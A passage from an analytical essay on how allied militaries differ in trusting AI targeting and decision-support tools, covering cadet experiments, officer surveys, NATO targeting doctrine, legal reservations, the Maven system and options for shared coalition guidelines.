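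Accounts of the crew's mistake differ. Kahn and colleagues write in their 2026 paper on West Point cadets that the crew rejected the system's output, while the 2024 comparison reports only that the crew did not seem to recognise it. If the sailors saw the correct information and disbelieved it, they showed algorithm aversion, and training might have taught them when to trust the system. If they misread the screen under stress, their opinion of the system hardly mattered, and a clearer display or a calmer division of work would have helped more.

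The two disasters also make the contrast between the services look clearer than it is. The manual that urges caution appeared three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned. It also tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come, which could easily kill the crew of a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Some of the difference may come from the job, since a battery's crew has less time to think when facing ballistic missiles, and a cruiser carries a large crew. Nobody has counted how often Patriot and Aegis crews follow bad output, so we can't tell whether the gap between them is larger than the one between, say, British and German officers.

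### Cadets and civilians on the same task

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the aircraft-identification task from the nine-country experiment. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

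That made the groups similar in age and education, but not in much else.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| AI background score (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The paper reports several measures of how people responded to advice, and the percentages depend heavily on which rounds are counted. In "easy" rounds, participants could see every feature they needed to check the advice.

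| Result | Rounds in the total | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer | All rounds with advice, from a human or an AI | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer | Not stated | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | All easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | Easy rounds in which the AI was wrong (model's estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after right AI advice | All easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

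By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The cadets' estimate of 8.3% is uncertain because it rests on only 20 mistakes, but its 95% confidence interval (4.4% to 12.1%) is still below the civilians' (15.0% to 21.3%).

The real gap between the cadets and the civilians may be wider. Wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right, and the cadets were right more often in the practice rounds, so it had more chances to mislead them. If both groups' first answers were as accurate in the real rounds as in the practice rounds, wrong advice misled the cadets in about 11% of the cases where it could have, and the civilians in about 35%.

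The rates for rejecting right advice are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues expected less algorithm aversion among the cadets and found almost no difference. But their count seems to include people whose own answers already matched the AI's advice. Each round had a four-in-nine chance of bringing AI advice, so 702 civilians with five easy rounds each should have received it about 1,560 times. The paper's total is 1,592, which is practically every easy round with AI advice. A civilian who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would therefore count as averse to algorithms. AI-reliance, which leaves such cases out, would be a fairer measure, and the data for it should already exist.

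The two groups also responded differently to descriptions of the adviser. On the paper's lower, unexplained base, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and 4.6% when told it was still in training. Civilians changed theirs 11.7% and 11.4% of the time, respectively. Cadets changed their answers at nearly the same rate whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%).

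Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system. In the experiment, though, chance decided whether the advice was right, whatever the description, so cadets who trusted the description gained nothing by it. In a coalition, another country's engineers may have written the description, and the Australian commander's score of 0.94 is only as reliable as the testing behind it.

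A questionnaire about trust would have missed most of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the civilians. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's uses but also more worried about its dangers. Asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than people, cadets disagreed by a margin of 7 percentage points and civilians agreed by a margin of 27. These differences nearly cancel out in the overall trust score.

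### Where the cadets' advantage comes from

Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped, though they admit they cannot prove it. West Point teaches every cadet about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was leadership alongside machines. If training is the cause, that is encouraging for allies because armed forces, as Kahn points out, have unusual control over their systems' users through doctrine, testing and rigorous training.

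One result doesn't fit this explanation well. The statistical model allowed for each person's AI background, beliefs about AI, practice score, age and sex. Being a West Point cadet still lowered the odds of following wrong advice by about 60%, and none of the other factors clearly predicted mistakes. If lessons about AI protected the cadets by teaching them more about it, people with higher background scores should have made fewer mistakes. The score may be too crude to show this effect, or the cadets may have benefited from practice in making decisions, which the experiment did not measure.

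Selection is a strong rival explanation. West Point chooses its students from a large pool of applicants, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians' practice score was 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking a machine's advice. Some of what looks like automation bias among the civilians may therefore have been reasonable, although practice scores did not predict mistakes in the statistical model, which is evidence against this reading. Effort could matter too, because the cadets were responding to their own course director and the civilians to a polling company.

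Nationality also confounds the comparison, because the cadets were attending an American academy while the civilians came from nine countries, including China and Russia. Comparing the cadets with only the young Americans in the civilian sample would remove most of this problem. There may be only about 80 of these young Americans, if the countries contributed equally, but even a rough answer would be useful.

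The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022, so by their own account the gap affected at least one of the measures they compared.

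The West Point cadets changed their answers nine percentage points less often than the civilians. In the full nine-country experiment, nationality could have moved a typical country at most about five points from the average on AI advice. Military education and selection may therefore matter more than nationality, but the West Point figure includes some effect of nationality, so subtracting one number from the other would be misleading. Testing the same cadets on arrival and again before graduation would separate the effects of training from those of selection. An ally should have that result before copying West Point's syllabus, which would be of little use if the cadets' advantage came from selection.

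### Advice on questions with no visible answer

A cadet could check the AI's advice about an aircraft by looking at its wings and tail, but many decisions in war can't be checked this way. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

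Each cadet then faced an imaginary war with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about four million. After the cadet chose, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths. The cadet chose again, and the adviser then recommended protecting civilians.

The first recommendation changed the minds of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one, or just under half of each group. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their minds again after the second recommendation. Of the 30, 16 ended with their original decision and 14 with a different one.

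No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer only because someone had asked again. There was also no right answer, so none of these changes counts as automation bias. Still, the result is a reason not to read too much into the West Point figures. Officers who resist bad advice about the shape of a wing may be much easier to sway on whether an expected number of civilian deaths is acceptable. The law leaves that question to human judgment, and allied legal officers are likely to argue over it.

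### What serving officers say

Cadets have not yet commanded troops in war, and the evidence on experienced officers comes from surveys of their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior command. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to *Trust but Verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute article on the same survey.

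Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, such as the technology's precision, its purpose and the number of civilians it killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a human and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. International regulation raised it by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. The officers read about battlefield technology, so the results probably apply better to weapons than to advice on whether to start a war, although Lushenko presents them as evidence about strategic decisions.

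Telling the officers that China or Russia had adopted the technology made no clear difference to their trust. Americans polled by Gallup, however, said they would be more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries did so first. These results are compatible because people can want a weapon that an enemy has without trusting the weapon.

The next month, the same survey went to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. The Modern War Institute reports that these cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentify targets more often, especially if those systems contributed heavily to the mission. A colonel and a new lieutenant in the same American headquarters might disagree about an acceptable error rate, and a coalition that recorded a single "American"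 level of trust would miss that disagreement.

Rank may also affect how honestly people act on their doubts. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says that the military has socialised senior officers to support systems they don't trust, because its leaders keep describing the technology as decisive. If that is right, an officer might approve a system in a meeting and then ignore it in an operation. Sparrow, a philosopher, cautions that younger people who grow up with a technology may be used to it without understanding it, and may have stopped noticing its faults.

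Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. The officers had roughly ten to fifteen years of service and came from every branch of the armed forces and the Border Guard. Turunen and Keinonen told them to assume that the law allowed each use of AI and that other NATO members had approved something similar. This is useful because it removes two of the reasons an officer might give for caution, so the answers are closer to personal and professional opinion.

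The Finnish officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as people stayed involved in decisions. Many said they would rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield only if the system had proved itself in testing and they understood how it worked. They were warier of letting AI command soldiers, and one suggestion was that it could give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers' demand as a human on the loop, but in several of the comments they describe, officers ask for a human to have the last word, which sounds more like a human in the loop. A drafter could not tell from the summary which one these officers would insist on.

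Their opinions also changed quickly. One statement proposed limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. By autumn 2025 most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible, and officers argued that limits would give the adversary an advantage. The change of students on the course each year, the war in Ukraine and rapid progress in AI may each explain part of the shift.

American and Finnish officers thus set similar conditions for trusting AI. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues, which found that senior British officers weigh largely the same factors. The similarity may reflect a professional culture that officers share across borders, or it may be that almost anyone would prefer a precise, well-tested system to an unreliable one. The studies asked different questions, and Lushenko, like Turunen and Keinonen, is careful about comparing countries and notes a lack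 of evidence on how culture shapes military trust in AI.

### Mission command

Armed forces also differ in how much freedom they give subordinates. Under mission command, a commander states the aim and leaves the method to subordinates. The idea comes from the German army, which calls it *Auftragstaktik*. It is part of American, British and NATO doctrine, though forces vary in how far they practise it.

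Mission command could make officers either more or less willing to delegate to machines. An officer used to giving subordinates an aim and a few limits might easily do the same with an autonomous weapon. But the method relies on subordinates who understand the aim well enough to abandon the plan when circumstances change. Suppose a lieutenant ordered to stop enemy tanks at a bridge finds it crowded with refugees. The lieutenant can hold fire and look for another way to stop the tanks. A weapon programmed to destroy vehicles on the bridge has only its target description to guide it. An officer who takes mission command seriously might therefore conclude that it shouldn't be used with machines.

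Command style may also affect how people treat advice. An officer used to adapting orders may find it easier to question a recommendation, while one who expects detailed instructions may treat it as another instruction, as some airline crews did when they deferred to the computer like a senior colleague. But an officer confident enough to overrule bad advice may also overrule good advice. If these guesses are right, forces that practise mission command should show less automation bias and more algorithm aversion than forces that rely on detailed orders.

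AI could in turn weaken mission command. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), which draws on interviews with British defence practitioners and legal experts, suggests that AI could give commanders greater agility and visibility. A general who can see every platoon on a screen may be tempted to direct each one. If generals did so, junior officers would lose the habit of deciding for themselves and become somewhat less ready to challenge a machine, even though mission command remained in the army's doctrine.

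Testing these predictions requires an experiment, because interviews can only record what practitioners expect. Neither the West Point study nor the American and Finnish surveys varied how much freedom people's orders gave them. Researchers could vary this in the aircraft task by giving half the officers from each ally only the aim, such as protecting friendly aircraft, and the other half a detailed procedure. They would then count how often each group followed wrong advice and rejected right advice.

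Researchers would also need to check what the officers' units actually do. US Army doctrine had encouraged initiative among subordinates since the early 1980s, yet in 2003 the Army's Patriot crews followed drills, with automatic operation as the default. A researcher who classified those crews by the Army's published command philosophy would have put them in the wrong group.

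## Finding where differences cause trouble in a combined operation

In a combined operation, forces from several countries fight together, and officers with different rules and training handle the same target in turn. The Australian commander with ninety seconds to decide is near the end of that sequence. The recommendation arrives at 2:47 in the morning, for one of seven targets that the combined headquarters has been working on since the previous shift. By then a partner's sensors, analysts and model have all shaped it, and a mistake by any of them may not show on the commander's screen.

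NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out how allies should divide this work, and NATO offers it as a framework for countries outside the alliance. Political authority starts with the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat, and passes through NATO's supreme commander in Europe to lower headquarters. Countries and commands nominate targets, NATO staff validate them, and someone must make a legal assessment before any attack. The laws of the host country and of every country that sends forces apply throughout.

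The table follows a target that an AI model recommends.

| Step | Whose rule applies | What can go wrong if allies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing sensor data | The country that collected the data | A restriction hides evidence that another ally needs |
| Recommending a target | The country that built or configured the model | Officers read the same score differently, or two models disagree |
| Giving legal advice | Each country's own law, plus the coalition's rules of engagement | Lawyers reach different answers on the same facts |
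| Authorising the attack | The coalition and the commander's own country | A commander applies a partner's threshold without noticing |
| Attacking | The country that owns the weapon, and the host country | An ally withholds an aircraft or a base at the last moment |
| Reviewing the attack | Each country whose forces took part | Investigators cannot get the partner's records |

### From shared data to a recommendation

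Allies have long protected their sources by sharing finished intelligence reports instead of the raw data behind them. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI makes this harder. Models need raw data in bulk, and the technical details attached to an image can reveal what a country's satellites can and cannot detect. Governments also worry about what an ally will do with the data. Turkey, for example, may have attacked Kurdish forces in northern Syria using intelligence that allies had shared for the campaign against Islamic State. An enemy could also plant false data with the ally that has the weakest data security, and the errors could then spread to every ally's models.

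Countries therefore attach conditions to what they share, and software can now enforce some of them. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the American officer in charge of AI for NATO's Maven task force, gave an example in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. If a country marks a commercial image "not for targeting", a tag in the file keeps it out of the targeting workflow, so a tired analyst cannot use it by mistake.

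This is safer than relying on people to read a warning, but it could hide something important. Suppose the restricted image shows children arriving at a building next to the target. If the tag works as Lubecke describes, an officer planning the strike in that workflow would not see the image. The country that imposed the restriction probably wanted to keep its data from helping an attack, and would not want to hide a reason to call one off. A coalition needs to know whether each restriction covers evidence against a strike as well as evidence for it.

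The next problem arises when allied models disagree. In 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described a hypothetical case at an American conference. Two NATO members each train a model using their own satellite images and labelling conventions, then send a commander contradictory reports. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, on what basis and with what confidence, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*.

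Some invented numbers show what the commander would need to know. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a missile launcher or a lorry. One ally's model, which is right 90% of the time, identifies it as a launcher. Another's, which is right 80% of the time, identifies it as a lorry. If the models make their mistakes independently, the odds that it is a launcher are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=2.25$$

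to one, or about 69%. A commander who had seen only the first report would have put the chance at 90%. The calculation also requires both error rates, measured in conditions like those of the operation, and some idea of whether the models learned from the same mislabelled images. Lynch wants allies to agree on how they train and document models, how they mark AI-enabled products, and which levels of confidence are good enough for which purposes.

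A score of 0.94 also needs explaining, because it could mean that the model has identified the right man, the right building or the right kind of vehicle.

### Legal advice from several lawyers

Even within NATO, two lawyers advising on the same strike could use the same doctrine and disagree, because member states have recorded different reservations to it. The United States recorded ten reservations to the 2021 text, and Germany and Belgium recorded their own.

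Under the NATO text, an object normally used by civilians is presumed not to be contributing to military action if there is doubt. In one of its reservations, the United States holds that customary law contains no such presumption, and that applying one might demand more certainty than combat allows. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.94 that a house is a command post. Neither position specifies how much doubt matters, so the remaining 0.06 could be decisive for one side's lawyer and irrelevant to the other's.

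Another reservation concerns places with both military and civilian uses. Under the NATO text, a hospital that an enemy also uses as a command post keeps its protected status as long as it still treats patients. The United States holds that such a place loses its protection, because otherwise an enemy could shield a headquarters by putting it in a working hospital. Germany takes a similar position in its own reservation, regarding any dual-use facility as a valid military objective by definition. Ranking allies on a single scale from cautious to permissive, based on their statements on autonomous weapons, would have led someone to expect Germany to disagree with the United States here.

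NATO has accommodated such disagreements through what its lawyers call legal interoperability. Hill, the alliance's former legal adviser, describes the idea in *AI’s Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*. Allies need not all accept the same body of law, and NATO expects each to follow the law that binds it. This has let countries with different treaty obligations fight together, but it depends on each country's lawyers having time to apply their own law.

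A lawyer's approval also means different things in different headquarters. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether they should. In the article's example, an enemy commander who has killed many coalition soldiers is hiding near a site of great cultural importance. A strike would be lawful, but it would almost certainly wreck secret ceasefire talks in which the commander is involved. An officer from a force without a policy adviser in the room might take the lawyer's "yes" as permission to strike, while a British colleague would still expect to hear from the policy adviser.

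### Ninety seconds and a partner's tool

The Australian commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?", then uses the second radio to question the partner's intelligence staff before authorising the strike. The contributor to The Cove thinks the commander was lucky that this improvised procedure turned out to be the right one.

Besides the American formula, the contributor cites "appropriate human oversight" from a 2024 British directive and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO. Australia has not chosen among the three in its published doctrine, so the contributor finds that its commanders in practice follow whichever standard the partner has built into its targeting tool.

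Software designers set a standard of human judgment when they decide how high a score must be before a recommendation appears, what evidence is on the first screen and how many people must approve. Suppose the partner's rules require one approval and the Australians normally want two. If the screen has only one approval button, the second Australian has to check the target by radio, outside the system, before the ninety seconds run out. A hurried commander would be tempted to skip that check, and the tool would not record that it was skipped. Patriot's history makes the contributor's finding easier to believe, because a default setting became the crews' normal practice there too.

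It is less clear how common such short deadlines are. The War on the Rocks article takes an often-cited figure for the 2026 war with Iran, a thousand strikes in 24 hours, and calculates that this leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That would be true if a single team decided on every strike in turn. Ten teams sharing the work would have more than 14 minutes per decision, and planners may have studied some of the targets for months.

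Speed is central to Lin-Greenberg's argument about how AI strains alliances. Faster sensors and faster enemy weapons leave even a country acting alone with less time to decide, but allies also need time to bargain. If a model detects mobile missile launchers leaving their garrison in a crisis, governments may agree on what it has found and still disagree about whether to attack before the launchers disappear. Hill adds that some allies might turn against military AI because they see faster action as a way to bypass the North Atlantic Council and its consensus rule.

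Lin-Greenberg also argues that allies will hesitate because they trust AI to different degrees. The evidence is a 2018 survey in which 13% of people in Japan, 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey said they trusted AI. This argument is much weaker, because trust did not reliably predict how students used a machine's advice in Chien and colleagues' experiment. The argument about bargaining time would hold even if every ally trusted AI equally.

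### Vetoes over Kosovo, caveats in Afghanistan

Long before AI, coalitions had to manage differences in what their members permitted. In 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop the violence in Kosovo, member governments kept control over the choice of targets. In Afghanistan, they mostly restricted what their own troops could do.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* reports that NATO's first strikes on Yugoslavia covered only about fifty targets because members would not agree to more, although planners had data on far more. Governments expected the campaign to last a few days, but it lasted 78. GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a study by the American government's auditors, found that political leaders and top commanders at first approved fixed targets one by one. Even at the end, military commanders could approve only fixed military targets where estimated damage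 to civilians was low. Because approvals came sporadically, air forces struggled to hit related targets at the same time.

Many American participants told the auditors that such departures from their doctrine had lengthened the war, increased the damage to Yugoslavia and put allied forces at greater risk. These were mostly the views of American officers, who had wanted fewer restrictions. The auditors also noted that the nineteen members stayed united throughout, perhaps because of the same departures. A faster campaign with fewer allies, or one that lost its bases halfway through, might have gone worse.

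Approving targets individually would be almost impossible at the pace people cite for the Iran war. A force making a thousand strikes a day would get through fifty targets in 72 minutes. Governments that wanted a say would have to approve types of target in advance, such as fuel depots far from housing. A model might then be used to identify which buildings fit those types, and an ally's veto would depend on how accurately it did so.

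In Afghanistan, governments relied more on national caveats. German troops, for example, could not join their partners in the full range of NATO operations. Saideman and Auerswald conclude in *Comparing Caveats* that such restrictions made the alliance less effective and caused resentment within the coalition. *NATO at War* (2014) describes how caveats, limits on troop numbers and equipment shortages together eased the pressure on the insurgents. Since all three happened at once, it is hard to tell how much harm the caveats did on their own.

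Culture may be only part of the reason allies impose these caveats. Saideman (2009) took them to reflect profound differences among NATO countries on the use of force. *NATO in Afghanistan* (Auerswald and Saideman, 2014), which draws on more than 250 interviews with senior officials, puts more weight on forms of government. Presidents and single-party governments, as in the United States and Britain, face different constraints at home from coalition governments, such as those of Germany and the Netherlands. Both accounts could be partly right, since parties in a coalition may bargain over a caveat because their voters disagree about force. But if the form of government matters most, a planner can better predict an ally's next caveat from its coalition talks than from a survey of its values.

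A caveat on AI would also be harder to respect than most of those in Afghanistan. A headquarters can easily see whether it is sending a unit to a province that the unit's government has ruled out. But suppose a country forbids its pilots to attack any target nominated by an AI model unless a person has confirmed it from separate evidence. The pilot receives coordinates and a description, which may not show that a model was involved. Without a record of how the target got onto the list, the country must either trust the headquarters or refuse all its targets.

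Refusals can cause political friction between allies. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, warns that if some countries set stricter standards for the systems they contribute, others may feel that those countries are not taking an equal share of the risk to life. Host countries can cause similar friction. Lin-Greenberg suggests that Germany or South Korea might object to an ally's use of AI-enabled weapons on its territory. Together, the two countries hosted more than 60,000 American troops in 2020.

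### After the strike

If the strike goes wrong, each participating government will have to explain it at home. After an American strike in Kabul mistakenly killed civilians in 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, according to War on the Rocks. If AI had recommended the strike, they would also have needed the model version, the data it used and a record of what the commander saw on screen. In the Australian case, most of this information belongs to the partner, which may classify it or keep it for only a few weeks. An Australian court could then ask the commander for reasons that only the partner's engineers can provide.

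Updates make this worse, because a partner that retrains its model after the strike may not be able to reproduce the recommendation. The Cove article also raises the unsettled question of whether such a change should trigger a new legal review under Article 36. If one ally requires a review and its partner does not, both could be using the same tool when only one is allowed to rely on it.

### When one ally's software becomes common equipment

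Maven could remove some of these differences by putting allies on the same system. American commands around the world were already heavy users when NATO bought its own version from the American company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). NATO completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, only six months after outlining the requirement. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NCIA, the NATO agency that made the purchase, lists targeting among the system's uses.

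The system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and has approval to run on the alliance's classified network. SIGNAL Media reports that it has more than 10,000 users. Some allies are also buying the software for themselves. On 27 November Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million, and its defence minister promised that an authorised human would always make the decisions, according to Defence24's *Poland turns to Palantir*.

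A common system helps oversight because officers from different countries can look at the same map, and a country's restrictions can stay attached to its data. But officers on the same platform may be using different AI models. Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) explains that NATO's Maven can run any AI model, including ones from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. Two officers could therefore get contradictory answers from the same system. If they use the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both could be repeating the same mistake.

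Colonel Arnel David, the American director of NATO's Maven task force, argues that the alliance has full sovereignty over the system because it owns the data and servers and controls all updates. That is a good answer to fears that Palantir or Washington could read allied secrets, but it does not settle whose idea of human judgment the workflow follows. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that machines must communicate directly and "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change the course of a fight that is going badly. He was talking about future land warfare, so his comment may not describe how Maven works today. But it is hard to reconcile with the Polish minister's promise, and both men are discussing the future of the same family of software. Because NATO controls the updates, it could choose settings closer to the Polish view, but its members would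 first have to recognize that choosing a setting is a policy decision.

Politics in one country can also change the equipment that allies share. American forces used a version of Maven running Anthropic's Claude in the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks. The American government moved to end Anthropic's federal contract in February 2026, and the dispute was still in the courts in April. Officers who learn when to doubt one model may have to learn this again for its replacement, even if their own country had no part in the dispute.

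The common platform may not last either. Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir* reports that the Dutch army wants a European alternative by 2028 and that France and Germany have agreed to explore developing their own defence software. If they succeed, allies will depend less on the United States, but Lynch's commander may have more conflicting reports to reconcile.

### Telling rules, trust and words apart

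An allied officer may delay a strike that a partner's system has recommended because national rules forbid it, because the officer doubts the output, or because the two allies mean different things by a word such as "confirmed". These causes look the same to an impatient headquarters, but each leaves different evidence.

| Cause | How it shows in practice | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Different rules | Officers from one country stop at the same point, whatever the score and whoever is on duty | Ask whether they would go ahead if their own law and orders allowed it |
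| Different trust in the same output | Officers from the same country disagree with each other, and their decisions change with the score, the display or a recent error | Show them the evidence and the system's test record, and see whether they change their minds |
| Different understanding of the same words | Everyone agrees quickly, and the records later show that they did different things | Ask each officer separately to write down what the word requires |

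The American and NATO positions on doubt would produce a difference of rules. A more accurate model might make doubtful cases rarer, but lawyers would still need a rule for what to presume in those that remained. Turunen and Keinonen used a check like the one in the table when they told Finnish officers to assume that the law allowed each use of AI.

Excessive trust is harder to spot than excessive doubt because it causes no delay. An officer who accepts every recommendation looks efficient until one of them is wrong. A headquarters that studied only the recommendations its officers refused would miss the officers who follow bad advice. To find them, it would have to include some recommendations that it knew to be wrong, as experimenters do, and compare how officers from each country handled them.

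Misunderstood words can go unnoticed the longest. NATO's definition of a target can include a group of people whose attitudes it hopes to influence. The American definition covers something that performs a function for the threat. If a European officer adds a village council to a shared target list, meaning to send someone to talk to its members, an American colleague who reads the entry in the American sense would conclude that the council works for the enemy. Under NATO doctrine, calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and the legal assessment should catch the mistake, but by then the wrong description may have passed through several headquarters.

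AI adds many more such terms. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* cites an American study that identified 565 policy and ethical risks in the military use of autonomous systems, and argues that coalitions need a common technical glossary. By 2020, Hill had noticed that allied strategies used much the same vocabulary, with no clear agreement on how to apply it to a particular system.

Mistaking one cause for another wastes time and can make matters worse. An officer who refuses because of a national rule will still refuse after a course on trusting AI. If an officer has good reason to doubt the model, a waiver from their government will not resolve that doubt, and it might remove their only excuse for refusing. Remedies for conflicting thresholds, such as applying the stricter one, would not help two officers who both believe they have already met it.

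## Choosing the form of a shared guideline

Allies whose thresholds differ have at least five options. They can agree on common principles and leave the details to each country, or bind themselves to a common minimum. They can follow the rule of whichever country leads the operation, or set the shared system to apply the strictest rule that any of them has declared. They can also write a separate agreement for each mission.

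### Twenty drones in sixty seconds

Suppose two allies, A and B, share an air-defence battery at a base where both have troops. Twenty attack drones approach, and the crew must engage all of them within 60 seconds. Ally A requires a person to approve each target, which takes 8 seconds per target. Ally B allows a commander to approve a zone in advance, where the battery may fire at anything that matches the profile of an attack drone while an operator watches and can stop it. Two operators are on duty, one from each ally.

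An operator has time for seven approvals, which take 56 seconds. Approving all twenty drones individually therefore takes three operators:

$$\left\lfloor\frac{60}{8}\right\rfloor = 7 \qquad \left\lceil\frac{20}{7}\right\rceil = 3$$

The two operators on duty can approve firing on only fourteen of the twenty drones, and the other six get through. In B's zone, the battery can engage all twenty.

| Form of guideline | Whose rule applies | What the two operators may do |
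|---|---|---|
| **Common principles** | The guideline leaves this open | Engage fourteen or twenty, depending on who is in charge |
| **Binding common minimum** | Each ally's own, if it meets the minimum | Use the zone if the minimum allows it, though A's operator must still follow A's rule |
| **Lead nation's rule** | The leader's | Engage fourteen if A leads, twenty if B leads |
| **Strictest declared threshold** | A's | Engage fourteen |
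| **Mission agreement** | Whatever A and B agreed beforehand | Engage fourteen, twenty or some number in between |

A third operator would remove the conflict, because the crew could then engage all twenty drones under either ally's rule. But two of the three would have to approve seven drones each, which allows at most 8.6 seconds per approval. If each approval took 9 seconds, each operator would finish only six, and two drones would get through. A fourth operator would cut the load to five drones each and allow 12 seconds per approval. Adding operators is only a partial solution, though, because sixty drones would require nine operators, and an attacker can probably buy drones faster than a defender can train people.

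Counting only the drones makes the zone look better than it is. If a rescue helicopter entered the zone and the battery misclassified it as a drone, B's operator might have only a few seconds to notice.

### Common principles

NATO's members already share six Principles of Responsible Use, set out in the alliance's 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Lawfulness covers national as well as international law, so an ally can accept all six principles without changing its own rules.

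This makes principles quick to agree on, and they give officers, lawyers and manufacturers a common list of questions to ask about a new system. But principles cannot settle a dispute between two allies that both comply with them. A and B could each name the person responsible for engaging the drones, keep a record and stop the battery if it misbehaved. Oktenli (2026) objects in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act.

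Certification could make the principles more useful. In February 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a standard that would let developers show that a project follows the principles. An inspector could check that the battery keeps adequate records and that its stop button works. That would help both allies trust the equipment, but the crew would still not know whether they may use the zone.

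The United States launched a broader text in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should train people who use or approve AI systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It does not require a person to approve each attack. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 revision left this out.

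The most detailed principles come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. REAIM (2026), the outcome of the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, covers decision-support systems, which should support human judgment and not replace it. The human's role should suit the situation, the task and the system, and take account of training and fatigue. States should keep audit trails, write accountability into their rules of engagement and screen design, and share their policies where security allows. These provisions would apply to the tool that advised the Australian commander, even though it is outside both the Pentagon's directive and the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

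Fewer states have accepted this text than its predecessors. More than 50 endorsed the outcome of the 2023 summit and more than 60 that of 2024, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reported that only 35 of the 85 states at the February 2026 summit signed at first. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, including Australia, Japan, South Korea and 24 of NATO's 32 members. The NATO members not on the list are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

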